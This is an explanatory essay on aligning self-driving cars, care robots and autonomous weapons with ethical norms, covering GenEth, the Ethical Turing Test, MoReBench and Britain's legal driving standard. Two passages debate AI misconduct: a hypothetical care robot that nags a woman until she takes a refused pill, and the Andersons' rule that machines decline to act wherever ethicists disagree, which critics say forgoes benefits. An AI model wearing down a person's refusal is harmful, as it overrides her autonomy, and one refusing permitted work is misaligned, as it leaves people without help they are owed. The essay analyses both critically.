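# Aligning autonomous vehicles, care robots and weapons with ethical norms

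## Three kinds of machine and the moral choices they face

Self-driving cars, care robots and autonomous weapons act in the physical world without a person approving each action. Any of them can injure, demean or kill someone by acting wrongly. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and governments therefore argue over how these machines should behave and who should decide.

Most of the moral choices these machines face are ordinary. A driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. It can wait and hold up traffic, or it can pass to save its passenger a few seconds. The less room it leaves when passing, the more danger the cyclist is in. A care robot, which helps, monitors or keeps company with a person who needs care, reminds its owner to take her blood-pressure pill, and she refuses. The robot can drop the matter, remind her again in an hour, or message her daughter. A drone's camera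 picks up a man at the edge of a field holding something long that could be a rifle or a shovel, and the software either treats him as a target or does not. In each case, somebody decided in advance how the machine would act, even if only by leaving a setting at its default.

### The basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the world without a person approving each one. *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper from the UK-RAS Network, a British group of robotics researchers, describes such systems as "independent of human control". That overstates the case for most machines now in service, since people still decide where they may operate. According to the white paper, when a machine takes over a decision that people used to make, such as how to drive a car, the ethical concerns about that decision still apply.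 A driverless car, for example, must still leave cyclists a safe gap. Responsibility for the decision moves to the developers, to the operators or (the white paper leaves this open) to the machine.

Alignment means making a system behave according to the values or norms that ought to govern it. A norm is a rule or standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in a given situation. *A/IS culture and context*, which reproduces guidance from the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, notes that laws are the easy norms to find because governments publish them. Social and moral norms are harder to find because people express them through behaviour, language and custom, and they vary between families as well as between nations. The same guidance warns that the norms for self-driving vehicles may differ greatly from those for healthcare robots. It also recognises that norms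 can conflict. Often no available action satisfies every obligation, and a machine cannot simply stop when this happens.

The refused pill is a collision of this kind. Its ethically relevant features, meaning the aspects of an action that bear on whether it is right, are the harm of a missed dose, the benefit of a taken one, and respect for the woman's choice. An expert-derived norm for her robot would come from people with relevant training (ethicists, clinicians, lawyers, engineers) rather than from a poll or observed behaviour. A limit on how many times the robot may repeat a reminder would qualify if geriatricians and nurses agreed on it, but not if it were inferred from what most families put up with.

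### What is in use in late 2026

Driving is well ahead of the other two domains. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs about 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities and gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The company still needs remote staff for situations that a vehicle cannot handle.

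Care robots are more thinly spread and do more routine work. Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline* describes machines that carry laundry and meals around care homes and take residents to physiotherapy. Four homes in Slovenia are now adopting them. Other robots interact with residents directly, such as the small robot doll in a Seoul nursing home that O'Sullivan (2026) describes in *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, which speaks in a childish voice and urges a woman to eat and take her medicine. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the general-purpose home helper "mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer. The pressure to build one is clear from OECD figures cited by O'Sullivan, which show five long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65, a ratio that has barely changed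 in more than a decade.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The official definitions compared in Sari (2026) share this core. Most armed drones do not meet it. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that in Ukraine an operator usually finds and designates the target, and software steers the last seconds of the attack even if jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies now do this routinely. Full autonomy is rarer. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say it has been used in select instances but not widely rolled out.

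It is not always obvious which weapons count as autonomous. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde remarks in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley has chosen the class of target but left the machine to select the vehicle. The drone still counts as autonomous under the working definition of the UN's expert group. In an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group's chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for.

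### Three ways to fail

When an autonomous system does something it should not do, the norm may be wrong, the norm may be right but badly specified, or the machine may fail to follow a well-specified norm, and these problems need very different remedies.

Suppose engineers design a care robot to make sure its owner takes every prescribed dose, and it succeeds by nagging her until she gives in. The robot works as designed, but the norm is wrong, because an adult who understands her situation is entitled to refuse medicine. Better engineering would only make the robot better at overruling her. Copying human behaviour would not reliably prevent such mistakes either. *A/IS culture and context* observes that people expect some things of machines that they do not expect of one another, and vice versa.

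Bad specification happens when designers translate a sound norm into something that sensors can measure. The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was most likely looking for propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. Even if the people who launched it had meant to obey the law, the shape recorded by a camera would not have shown who used a tank's fuel or what destroying the tank would achieve that day.

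The same drone then missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, so it failed to carry out its instruction, whether or not the instruction was right. UK-RAS Network gives the example of a car's vision system that may fail to recognise some people as human if developers train it on ethnically skewed images. The car will then break the rule about giving way to pedestrians when it meets those people, even if the rule is correct and precisely written.

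An onlooker may not be able to tell these failures apart. A car might pass a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare because its maker considered that acceptable, because the maker specified "a safe distance" but chose the number carelessly, or because the sensors misjudged the position of the handlebars. An investigator would need the design documents and the vehicle's logs to find out which. Expert-derived norms can therefore do only so much, since ethicists and clinicians can correct a wrong norm and help engineers improve a bad specification, but they can't fix sensor errors.

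### How the domains differ

| | Driving | Elder care | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm, and did they consent? | Passengers, who chose the ride; cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, who did not | Mainly the person in care, whose consent may be partial or fading | The people under attack and civilians nearby, who did not |
| Is harm a failure or the purpose? | A failure | A failure, often slight and gradual | The purpose against a lawful target; a failure against anyone else |
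| Time to decide | Fractions of a second to seconds | Minutes to days | Seconds in the final approach; longer in planning |
| Do binding rules exist? | Yes: traffic law, mostly written for human drivers | In part: law on consent and privacy, and the duties of human carers | Yes: the law of war, but no treaty specific to autonomous weapons |
| Can outcomes be observed and counted? | Largely | Poorly | Poorly, and often only by the parties to the war |

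Consent matters because it determines whose values a machine may serve. A robotaxi passenger has accepted some risk, although in eight cities that passenger may be 13 years old, on an account linked to a parent's, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A cyclist on the same road has not accepted any. A norm for driving therefore has to cover how risk is shared as well as the total amount, and UK-RAS Network lists the redistribution of risk as an ethical issue in its own right. Consent can be complicated in elder care even though the person at risk is usually also the person the robot serves, because a relative or a care home may have bought the robot and the older person's capacity to consent may be declining. The standard procedure for setting norms doesn't work for weapons. *A/IS culture and context* recommends that designers study the community where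 a machine will operate, include its vulnerable groups and revise the norms in light of its feedback, but an army is unlikely to do that with the population it is attacking.

What counts as improvement depends on the machine's purpose. The maker of a car or a care robot can treat every injury as an error and work to reduce the number. A weapon exists to destroy things or hurt people, so its designers have to separate permitted harm from forbidden harm, and a weapon that obeys perfectly will still do wrong if its orders are wrong. Some proposed norms would apply however accurate the weapons became. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Its working paper, ICRC (2026), would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

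The three kinds of machine differ in how much time they have to consult a person. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so its designers must set a numerical passing distance in advance. A care robot whose patient refuses a pill can usually wait for a nurse. In war, some of the haste is due to physics and jamming, and some is the commanders' choice. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran this year, with AI helping to generate the targets. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Such a pace makes meaningful human control harder, because it requires that a system's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands them.

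Where binding rules already exist, much of the work shifts from finding the norm to specifying it. The law of war imposes three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

- Distinction: attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage.
- Precautions: take feasible steps to spare civilians.

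All three appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* quotes Article 48 for distinction, Queguiner places proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), and Diakonia cites Article 57 for precautions. The drafters wrote for human commanders and gave no unit for measuring what is "excessive". No more specific accord is close, since states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to keep discussing one until 2028.

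Autonomous vehicles also have an operational design domain, the conditions (place, weather, speed, task) in which a company or regulator has approved a system to act by itself. The vehicle does not need a norm for every situation because it is kept out of those its makers have not prepared for. These limits can change quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion of about that size within a week. In elder care, the rules are less specific on important points. Consent law protects a person's refusal, but it does not specify how many reminders turn encouragement into pressure.

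Counting comes last in the table but may matter most, because it determines whether anyone will discover a mistake. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports Waymo's own data on 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists. Outsiders have reason to check the comparison because Waymo made it itself, and the published figures give them something to check. The figures also help quantify residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied. At the reported rate, the fleet has been in roughly 180 injury crashes. The figures don't include close passes that frighten cyclists but cause no injury.

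Crash data would probably reveal a bad norm for passing cyclists within a few quarters. No comparable measure exists for a resident who takes her pills because a machine wore her down. LOVOT, a companion robot that a Danish company is exploring for elder care, has more than 50 touch sensors, microphones, a thermal camera and a 360-degree camera, according to Gulf News' *Meet LOVOT* (2026), but none of them measures whether she felt bullied. In war, the party that killed people is often the one best placed to count them. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting. A bad norm for how a care robot responds to refused pills, or how a weapon treats men holding long objects, could remain in place for years, so it matters much more who wrote it and on what grounds.

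There are four main views on where a machine's norms should come from. The first is that they should come from ethicists, especially from the points on which ethicists agree even when their theories differ. The second is that they should come from law and the duties that already bind a driver, a nurse or a soldier. The third is that they should come from the public, above all the people whom the machine will affect. The fourth is that machines should not make moral choices. Humans should keep those decisions, and engineers should confine the machine to work that does not require them.

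## Norms drawn from the agreement of ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, want machines' norms to come from ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the main program they wrote to make this possible. An ethicist enters example dilemmas and states which action is better in each, and GenEth works out a general principle that fits all the answers. A machine can then use the principle to rank its possible actions.

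### Agreement on cases

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that explicit ethical principles, determined by a consensus of ethicists, should guide autonomous systems. A principle is explicit if people can read it, check it and trace it back to the cases behind it. They contrast this approach with the usual practice, in which designers prohibit particular kinds of bad behaviour as they think of them. Such prohibitions often restrict a machine more than necessary, and they never direct it to help someone.

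The Andersons rely on ethicists agreeing about which features of a particular case matter and which action is better, even though ethicists have argued for centuries about the right moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and a Kantian, who does not, can both want a car to brake for a child. The Andersons take their framework from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described prima facie duties, which bind unless another duty overrides them. Defenders of Ross's approach have given no general procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence, and have said that the answer is intuitively obvious in the particular case. The Andersons propose to collect those answers and have a program infer the procedure from them.

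They also expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is plausible when a machine serves one person. If a patient wants a glass of water at three in the morning, ethicists might disagree over how much sleep a human carer should give up to bring it, but a robot doesn't need sleep. The claim is less plausible for a car passing a cyclist. The car divides risk between its passenger and the cyclist, which raises the question of how people should treat one another, in this case how much danger one person may impose on another to save a few seconds.

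The Andersons don't want machines to make decisions where ethicists disagree. Their 2014 paper rules out machine decisions wherever there is "genuine disagreement among ethicists". The 2015 paper rules them out wherever there is "no consensus at present", which is stricter because it also covers questions that nobody has yet put to ethicists. *GENETH*, an earlier account of the GenEth program, calls the consensus "revisable", so the boundary can move. The Andersons think the program can help move it by revealing whether the ethicists see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

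*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, objects to the rule that a machine should act only where ethicists agree. Declining to act is also a moral decision, and it forgoes the machine's benefits, such as the traffic accidents that autonomous cars could prevent. The objection is strongest when the rule applies to a machine in the middle of a task. A care robot can leave a contested choice to a nurse, but a moving car that declines to choose between two paths will still continue along one of them. The rule works better as a condition on deployment, under which a machine should not get a job if ethicists can't agree on the choices that the job regularly involves. Even then, somebody has to weigh the lost benefits against the danger of acting on a contested norm, and the rule doesn't help with that.

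### How GenEth builds a principle

GenEth starts with no knowledge of which duties matter. It has only a format for describing them:

- A feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy, is an integer for the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative) in an action.
- A duty tells the machine to minimise or maximise a feature. Another integer gives the degree to which an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
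- An action is a tuple, or ordered list, of its scores on all the duties. Nothing else about the action counts.
- A case is the difference between two actions. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's to get a positive case, and swaps the two to get a negative case.
- A principle is one or more sets of lower bounds on these differences. One action ranks above another if the differences between them meet every bound in at least one set.

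In symbols, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where Δdᵢ is a₁'s score on duty i minus a₂'s score, and each v is a lower bound. A simpler program would give every duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. The Andersons rejected that design because, they report, they had already proved that linear weights cannot capture the way duties interact.

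GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The earlier paper illustrates it with a single duty, on which an action can score 1, 0 or −1. If the better action satisfies the duty and the worse one violates it, Δd is 2 in the positive case and −2 in the negative case. GenEth begins with the loosest possible bound, Δd ≥ −2, which covers both cases. It then raises the bound by one, to −1, which covers only the positive case, so it stops.

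A rule requiring a difference of exactly 2 would also fit the example, but it would not generalize to new cases. The looser rule correctly covers an unseen case with a difference of 1. But it also covers a difference of 0, where neither action is better, so the ethicist has to enter such ties as negative cases before GenEth raises the bound to 1. Anderson and Anderson therefore call the program's verdicts on untested cases provisional.

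When there are several duties, raising the bounds far enough to exclude the negative cases may also exclude a positive one. GenEth then adds a second set of bounds, starts it at the loosest setting, and raises it until it covers at least one of the leftover positive cases and no negative ones. It repeats this until the principle is complete (covers every positive case) and consistent (covers no negative case).

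The list of duties grows as the ethicist resolves contradictions. Suppose an ethicist scores mild speeding and reckless speeding both at −1, but wants the car to intervene only when the speeding is reckless. The two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. GenEth flags the conflict, and the ethicist must change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale so that reckless speeding scores −2. In the earlier paper's medication-reminding example, this kind of questioning increased the program's duties from one to four.

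### Six cases about taking the wheel

The 2014 paper's main example is a car with a human driver and an automated system that can take over. The driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the system must either take control or leave the driver alone. The example involves five duties: prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. Anderson and Anderson treat a collision as damage to vehicles, so hitting a pedestrian falls under the duty to prevent harm to people.

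In Case 2 the driver keeps wandering in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. On the five duties, in the order above, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Taking control is preferable, so GenEth subtracts the second tuple from the first and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), which means that taking control is 2 better on lane-keeping and 2 worse on autonomy. The table gives the same calculation for all six cases, with the part of the final principle that covers each.

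| Case | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Part 5 |
| 2. Driver wanders in and out of the lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Part 1 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Part 3 |
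| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | Parts 2 and 3 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | Part 4 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Part 3 |

GenEth learns from the cases one at a time. After Case 1, the principle has a single bound: the difference in autonomy must be at least −1. Case 2 breaks this bound because taking control is 2 worse on autonomy, so GenEth produces two alternatives. Either lane-keeping and autonomy must both be at least −1, or lane-keeping must be at least 1. Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm, but the bounds already cover it, so the principle stays the same. Case 4 widens the scales for collisions and harm. It also adds a third alternative, that collision prevention must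 be at least 1. The alternative that mentions autonomy gains a loose bound on harm of at least −3.

From all six cases, GenEth derives a principle with five parts. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy any of these:

1. Staying in lane ≥ 1.
2. Prevention of collision ≥ 1.
3. Prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1.
4. Keeping within the speed limit ≥ 1, and prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1.
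5. Staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and prevention of imminent harm all ≥ −1.

The published text pairs Case 1 with part 4 and Case 5 with part 5, but the pairings should be swapped. Case 1 fails part 4 because the difference in speed is 0, and Case 5 fails part 5 because the difference in autonomy is −2. The principle itself still covers all six positive training cases and none of the negative ones.

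Anderson and Anderson summarise the result informally: stay in lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. This is sensible enough, but some of the scores behind it are odd. Leaving the driver alone scores −2 on preventing harm in Case 4, where the vehicle behind will run into the car, but only −1 in Case 6, where the car will run into a pedestrian.

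The scores also describe outcomes as if they were certain. The Andersons leave time and probability to the machine's other components, which work out each feature's current value and pass it to the principle. Many ordinary driving decisions, such as how closely to pass a cyclist, involve small probabilities of serious harm. Whoever writes those components would therefore make many of the important decisions, and the ethicists' principle would receive only the resulting integers.

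### A case the principle cannot settle

A seventh case, which the Andersons did not enter, exposes a gap. A person has stepped into the road, the driver has not reacted, and the next lane is clear. The car will stay in its lane and hit the person unless the system takes control and steers out of the lane. The Andersons did not do the calculation for this case, but it needs only subtraction.

On the scale used in Case 6, staying in the lane scores (0, 1, 1, 0, −1) and leaving it scores (0, −1, −1, 0, 1). Staying minus leaving is (0, 2, 2, 0, −2). The difference in lane-keeping is at least 1, so staying is preferable by part 1. Leaving minus staying is (0, −2, −2, 0, 2). The difference in harm prevention is at least 1, so leaving is preferable by part 3. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Giving the person's death a worse score would not resolve this contradiction, because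 part 1 contains no limit on harm.

In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) define such a deadlock as two parts of a principle ranking a pair of actions in opposite directions. Neither action is then ethically preferable, and the principle gives no justification for choosing between them. According to Anderson and Anderson, a system may choose any of the equally preferable actions. Together, these two statements would let a car run the person down without breaking its principle, a result that ethicists seem very unlikely to endorse.

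The flaw comes from the way GenEth learns. Part 1 exists because of Case 2, in which nobody was in danger. The program raises a bound only when it must do so to exclude a negative case, so the principle allows whatever the ethicist leaves out. The five duties form ten pairs that could conflict, but the six cases cover only five of them. Neither lane-keeping nor collision prevention conflicts with harm in any of the cases. Part 2 therefore has the same flaw as part 1. It would rank hitting a pedestrian above hitting a parked car, while part 3 would rank them the other way.

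The Andersons answer that more cases will refine the principle. They acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do. GenEth also prompts the ethicist for duties and combinations of duties missing from the principle, so a longer session might well have brought up a person in the lane. One more case would be enough to repair part 1. If an ethicist entered the seventh case with the verdict that the car should leave its lane, GenEth could add a requirement to part 1 that the difference in harm prevention be at least −1. Case 2 would still satisfy part 1, but staying in the lane and hitting the person no longer would.

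The six original cases support this answer, but they also show a weakness in it. The principle that GenEth had derived after Case 4 would have let the driver hit the pedestrian in Case 6. Leaving the driver alone is 2 better on autonomy, 2 worse on harm and equal on lane-keeping. That satisfied the alternative that required autonomy of at least −1 and harm of at least −3, and nothing in the principle favoured taking control. The later cases corrected this. Software can easily detect a deadlock by checking whether two actions outrank each other, and can then alert someone, but this check doesn't catch a clear verdict for the wrong action. Nobody can be sure how many such verdicts remain after six cases, or even after sixty.

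GenEth is also in tension with the Andersons' own rule. It looks for the most general principle that fits its cases so that machines can act in situations the ethicists never discussed. But under the rule's 2015 wording, a machine should not decide where there is currently no consensus, and nobody has established a consensus on a case that no ethicist has judged. The Andersons could reply that agreement on the principle extends to whatever follows from it. The driving example makes that hard to accept, because people who agreed on all six verdicts would probably reject some of the principle's implications.

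### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. The test compares the action an ethicist chooses in a dilemma with the one the program chooses. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminding, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's.

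The 88% figure combines training cases with new ones, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the principles work on new cases. About 60% of the questions were training cases. A complete and consistent principle reproduces every verdict in its training cases, so on those questions the program was bound to give the project's own answers. Those questions tested whether the other ethicists shared the project's verdicts. This matters because the method depends on those verdicts being a real consensus, but it does not show that the principle generalises.

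One of the five was also the project's ethicist, and agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so without the project's ethicist, the score is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features involved. This would probably work, but partly because the ethicists would then be judging something closer to the simplified description the program works from.

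All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson take this to show a consensus on all 28. But five people choosing between two actions always produce a majority, so the result shows only that the majority sided with the program each time. If three out of five ethicists count as a consensus, the Andersons' rule about disagreement will hardly ever stop a machine from deciding.

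The ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration, where a health care worker must decide whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision as final. They agreed more clearly in the other three domains. The Andersons find this reassuring because they think treatment reconsideration is so sensitive that few people would expect a machine to handle it. But a care robot deciding whether to repeat a reminder after a refusal faces a milder version of the same question.

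### Putting the principle in a robot

A principle that can compare two actions can also rank a longer list. Anderson and Anderson programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with such a principle, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applied the approach to elder care with a simulated robot and a real one.

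Liao and colleagues describe how the robot chooses among six possible actions, including charging its battery, reminding a patient about medication and notifying an overseer. Ten yes-or-no perceptions describe its situation. A decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained with examples, converts these perceptions into a score for every action on each of seven duties. A principle with ten alternative sets of bounds then ranks the actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one. The robot therefore relies on the ethicist's judgement for both the verdicts underlying the principle and the scores to which the principle is applied. An error in the scores could lead the robot to choose the wrong action even if the principle were perfect.

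Such a robot can explain its choices better than most machines. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can state how two options compared on each feature and cite the principle that decided between them. Liao and colleagues translate the process into formal arguments that can defeat one another. The robot performs the action whose argument is undefeated, and can cite the arguments that defeated the alternatives. Liao and colleagues treat perceptions the same way. If the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, the knowledge that the battery is faulty defeats the argument that it cannot be low.

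An explanation of this kind can be accurate and still cite a bad principle, but bad principles are much easier to find when they are stated explicitly. A reader can work out from the five-part driving principle that its first part sets no limit on harm. Finding the equivalent flaw in a neural network would take a great deal of testing, because its rules exist only as millions of numerical settings.

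The Andersons' later work also considers the views of people other than ethicists. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists a strand of research from 2020 on bringing public opinion into policy decisions.

### Asking for considerations instead of verdicts

Other researchers still draw on ethicists but don't require them to agree on what to do. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues start from the lack of agreement on a correct moral theory and give their robot cases from several ethical frameworks. The Andersons would say that agreement on theory is unnecessary. But if the frameworks recommend different actions in the same case, a robot still needs a way to choose between them.

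*MoReBench* (2025), the largest recent attempt to collect ethicists' judgements for machines, tests the moral reasoning of language models, the systems behind chatbots. For this test, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. A typical criterion names a consideration that a good answer should raise and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma and could add to or edit them.

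The criteria reward good reasoning whichever action it recommends. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scoring the reasoning avoids the need for consensus on verdicts, and it suits a model that advises someone on a personal decision. It is not enough for a car with a person in its lane, because the car's software has to select one action and the criteria do not determine which.

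It is also unclear how much ethicists are still needed to list the considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had language models write criteria for 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, as the experts had done. Three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89% of what the human criteria contained. In a separate comparison, models produced more than twice as many considerations that humans had missed as humans produced that models had missed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human-written criteria did not meet the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general.

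This result is tentative because another language model judged whether the criteria matched. Four much smaller models scored between 81.2% and 86.2%, about as well as the leading ones. Either listing moral considerations is easy for any language model, or the judging model accepted matches too readily. If it is easy, models could help with GenEth's weakest point by proposing combinations of duties that an ethicist forgot to enter, though ethicists would still have to supply the verdicts.

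*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) already divides the labour this way for robots, but works in the opposite direction from GenEth. An expert describes the robot's task and supplies broad principles such as beneficence and privacy. A language model drafts specific rules from them, and the expert reviews the rules and ranks them by priority. Planning software then uses the ranked rules to decide what the robot should do. The system is a research prototype, and its rules depend on how carefully the expert reads the drafts.

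*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process that involves more people. Developers start with principles from moral philosophy, such as benevolence and autonomy, and turn them into basic rules for what their machine can do. Domain experts and stakeholders then look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural problems, and the developers add exceptions or further rules. They repeat this until no two rules require conflicting operations at the same time. For example, a rule to stay in lane would conflict with a rule to avoid hitting people if a pedestrian were in the road, so the developers would have to write an exception before the car was deployed. As with GenEth, they can only do this if somebody has thought of that situation.

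## Norms drawn from law and the duties of a role

Legislatures, courts and professional bodies have worked out over generations what drivers, nurses and soldiers owe other people, and have revised their answers as disputes exposed mistakes. On one view, a machine that takes over one of these jobs should take over its duties too, so nobody needs to collect people's judgments on settled questions, such as whether a car should stop at a red light.

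### The argument from roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed defence of the idea. It argues against the common practice of fitting AI systems to what people prefer. Preferences change over time, depend on other people's, and sometimes result from addiction or oppression. They can also be morally unacceptable. A family's wish for a care robot to pester their mother until she takes her pill does not make pestering good care.

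Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its social role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting the autonomy of the person it helps and refusing to harm others. The researchers think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which means they are judging how well the chatbot does its job.

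The proposal also has practical advantages. A machine that follows a limited set of rules doesn't have to infer everybody's preferences and add them up. People who would never agree on a complete ranking of outcomes may still agree on who gives way at a junction.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds an argument from legitimacy. In a democracy, legal rules come from institutions with public authority, which a panel of ethicists or a car company lacks. Roles also explain why one set of norms would not suit all three kinds of machine. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a role gives its occupant permissions as well as obligations. A nurse may read a stranger's medical notes and a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter, but neither role grants the other's permissions. General principles miss such differences. *The relationship between professional and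 general ethics in generative AI* (2026) criticises the principles that the AI company Anthropic draws partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as too general from the perspective of a profession.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which may be new, rather than have the machine simply inherit a human's duties. This is useful for a machine with no human counterpart, such as the Seoul robot doll that is part nurse and part grandchild. But it gives up the main attraction of the argument from roles, which was that society had already settled what the duties are.

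Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several answers to the worry that negotiations might fail. Designers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Disagreement also does little harm in many cases, because each party can run its own system in its own way. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system imposes serious harm on outsiders. Cars and weapons both do this, so the argument relies most on existing law in those two domains.

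### The careful and competent driver

Britain has put the argument from roles into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a driver before the government can authorise it as self-driving. The Act also requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers, so the Act holds automated vehicles to a standard that already comes with the role of driver.

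By late 2026 the principles existed as a public draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten of them on 17 June, for a consultation that ran until 9 September. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers writing that week, noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier Act of 2018.

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels the Act allows. This is still meant to be better than average, since average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Law Commissions had earlier considered two other standards: matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed on little except that automated vehicles should be safer than human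 drivers in general.

Careful and competent driving has no clear definition, so the Department for Transport describes it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. Two official bodies have gone further by deriving norms from experts, in this case driving examiners rather than ethicists. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

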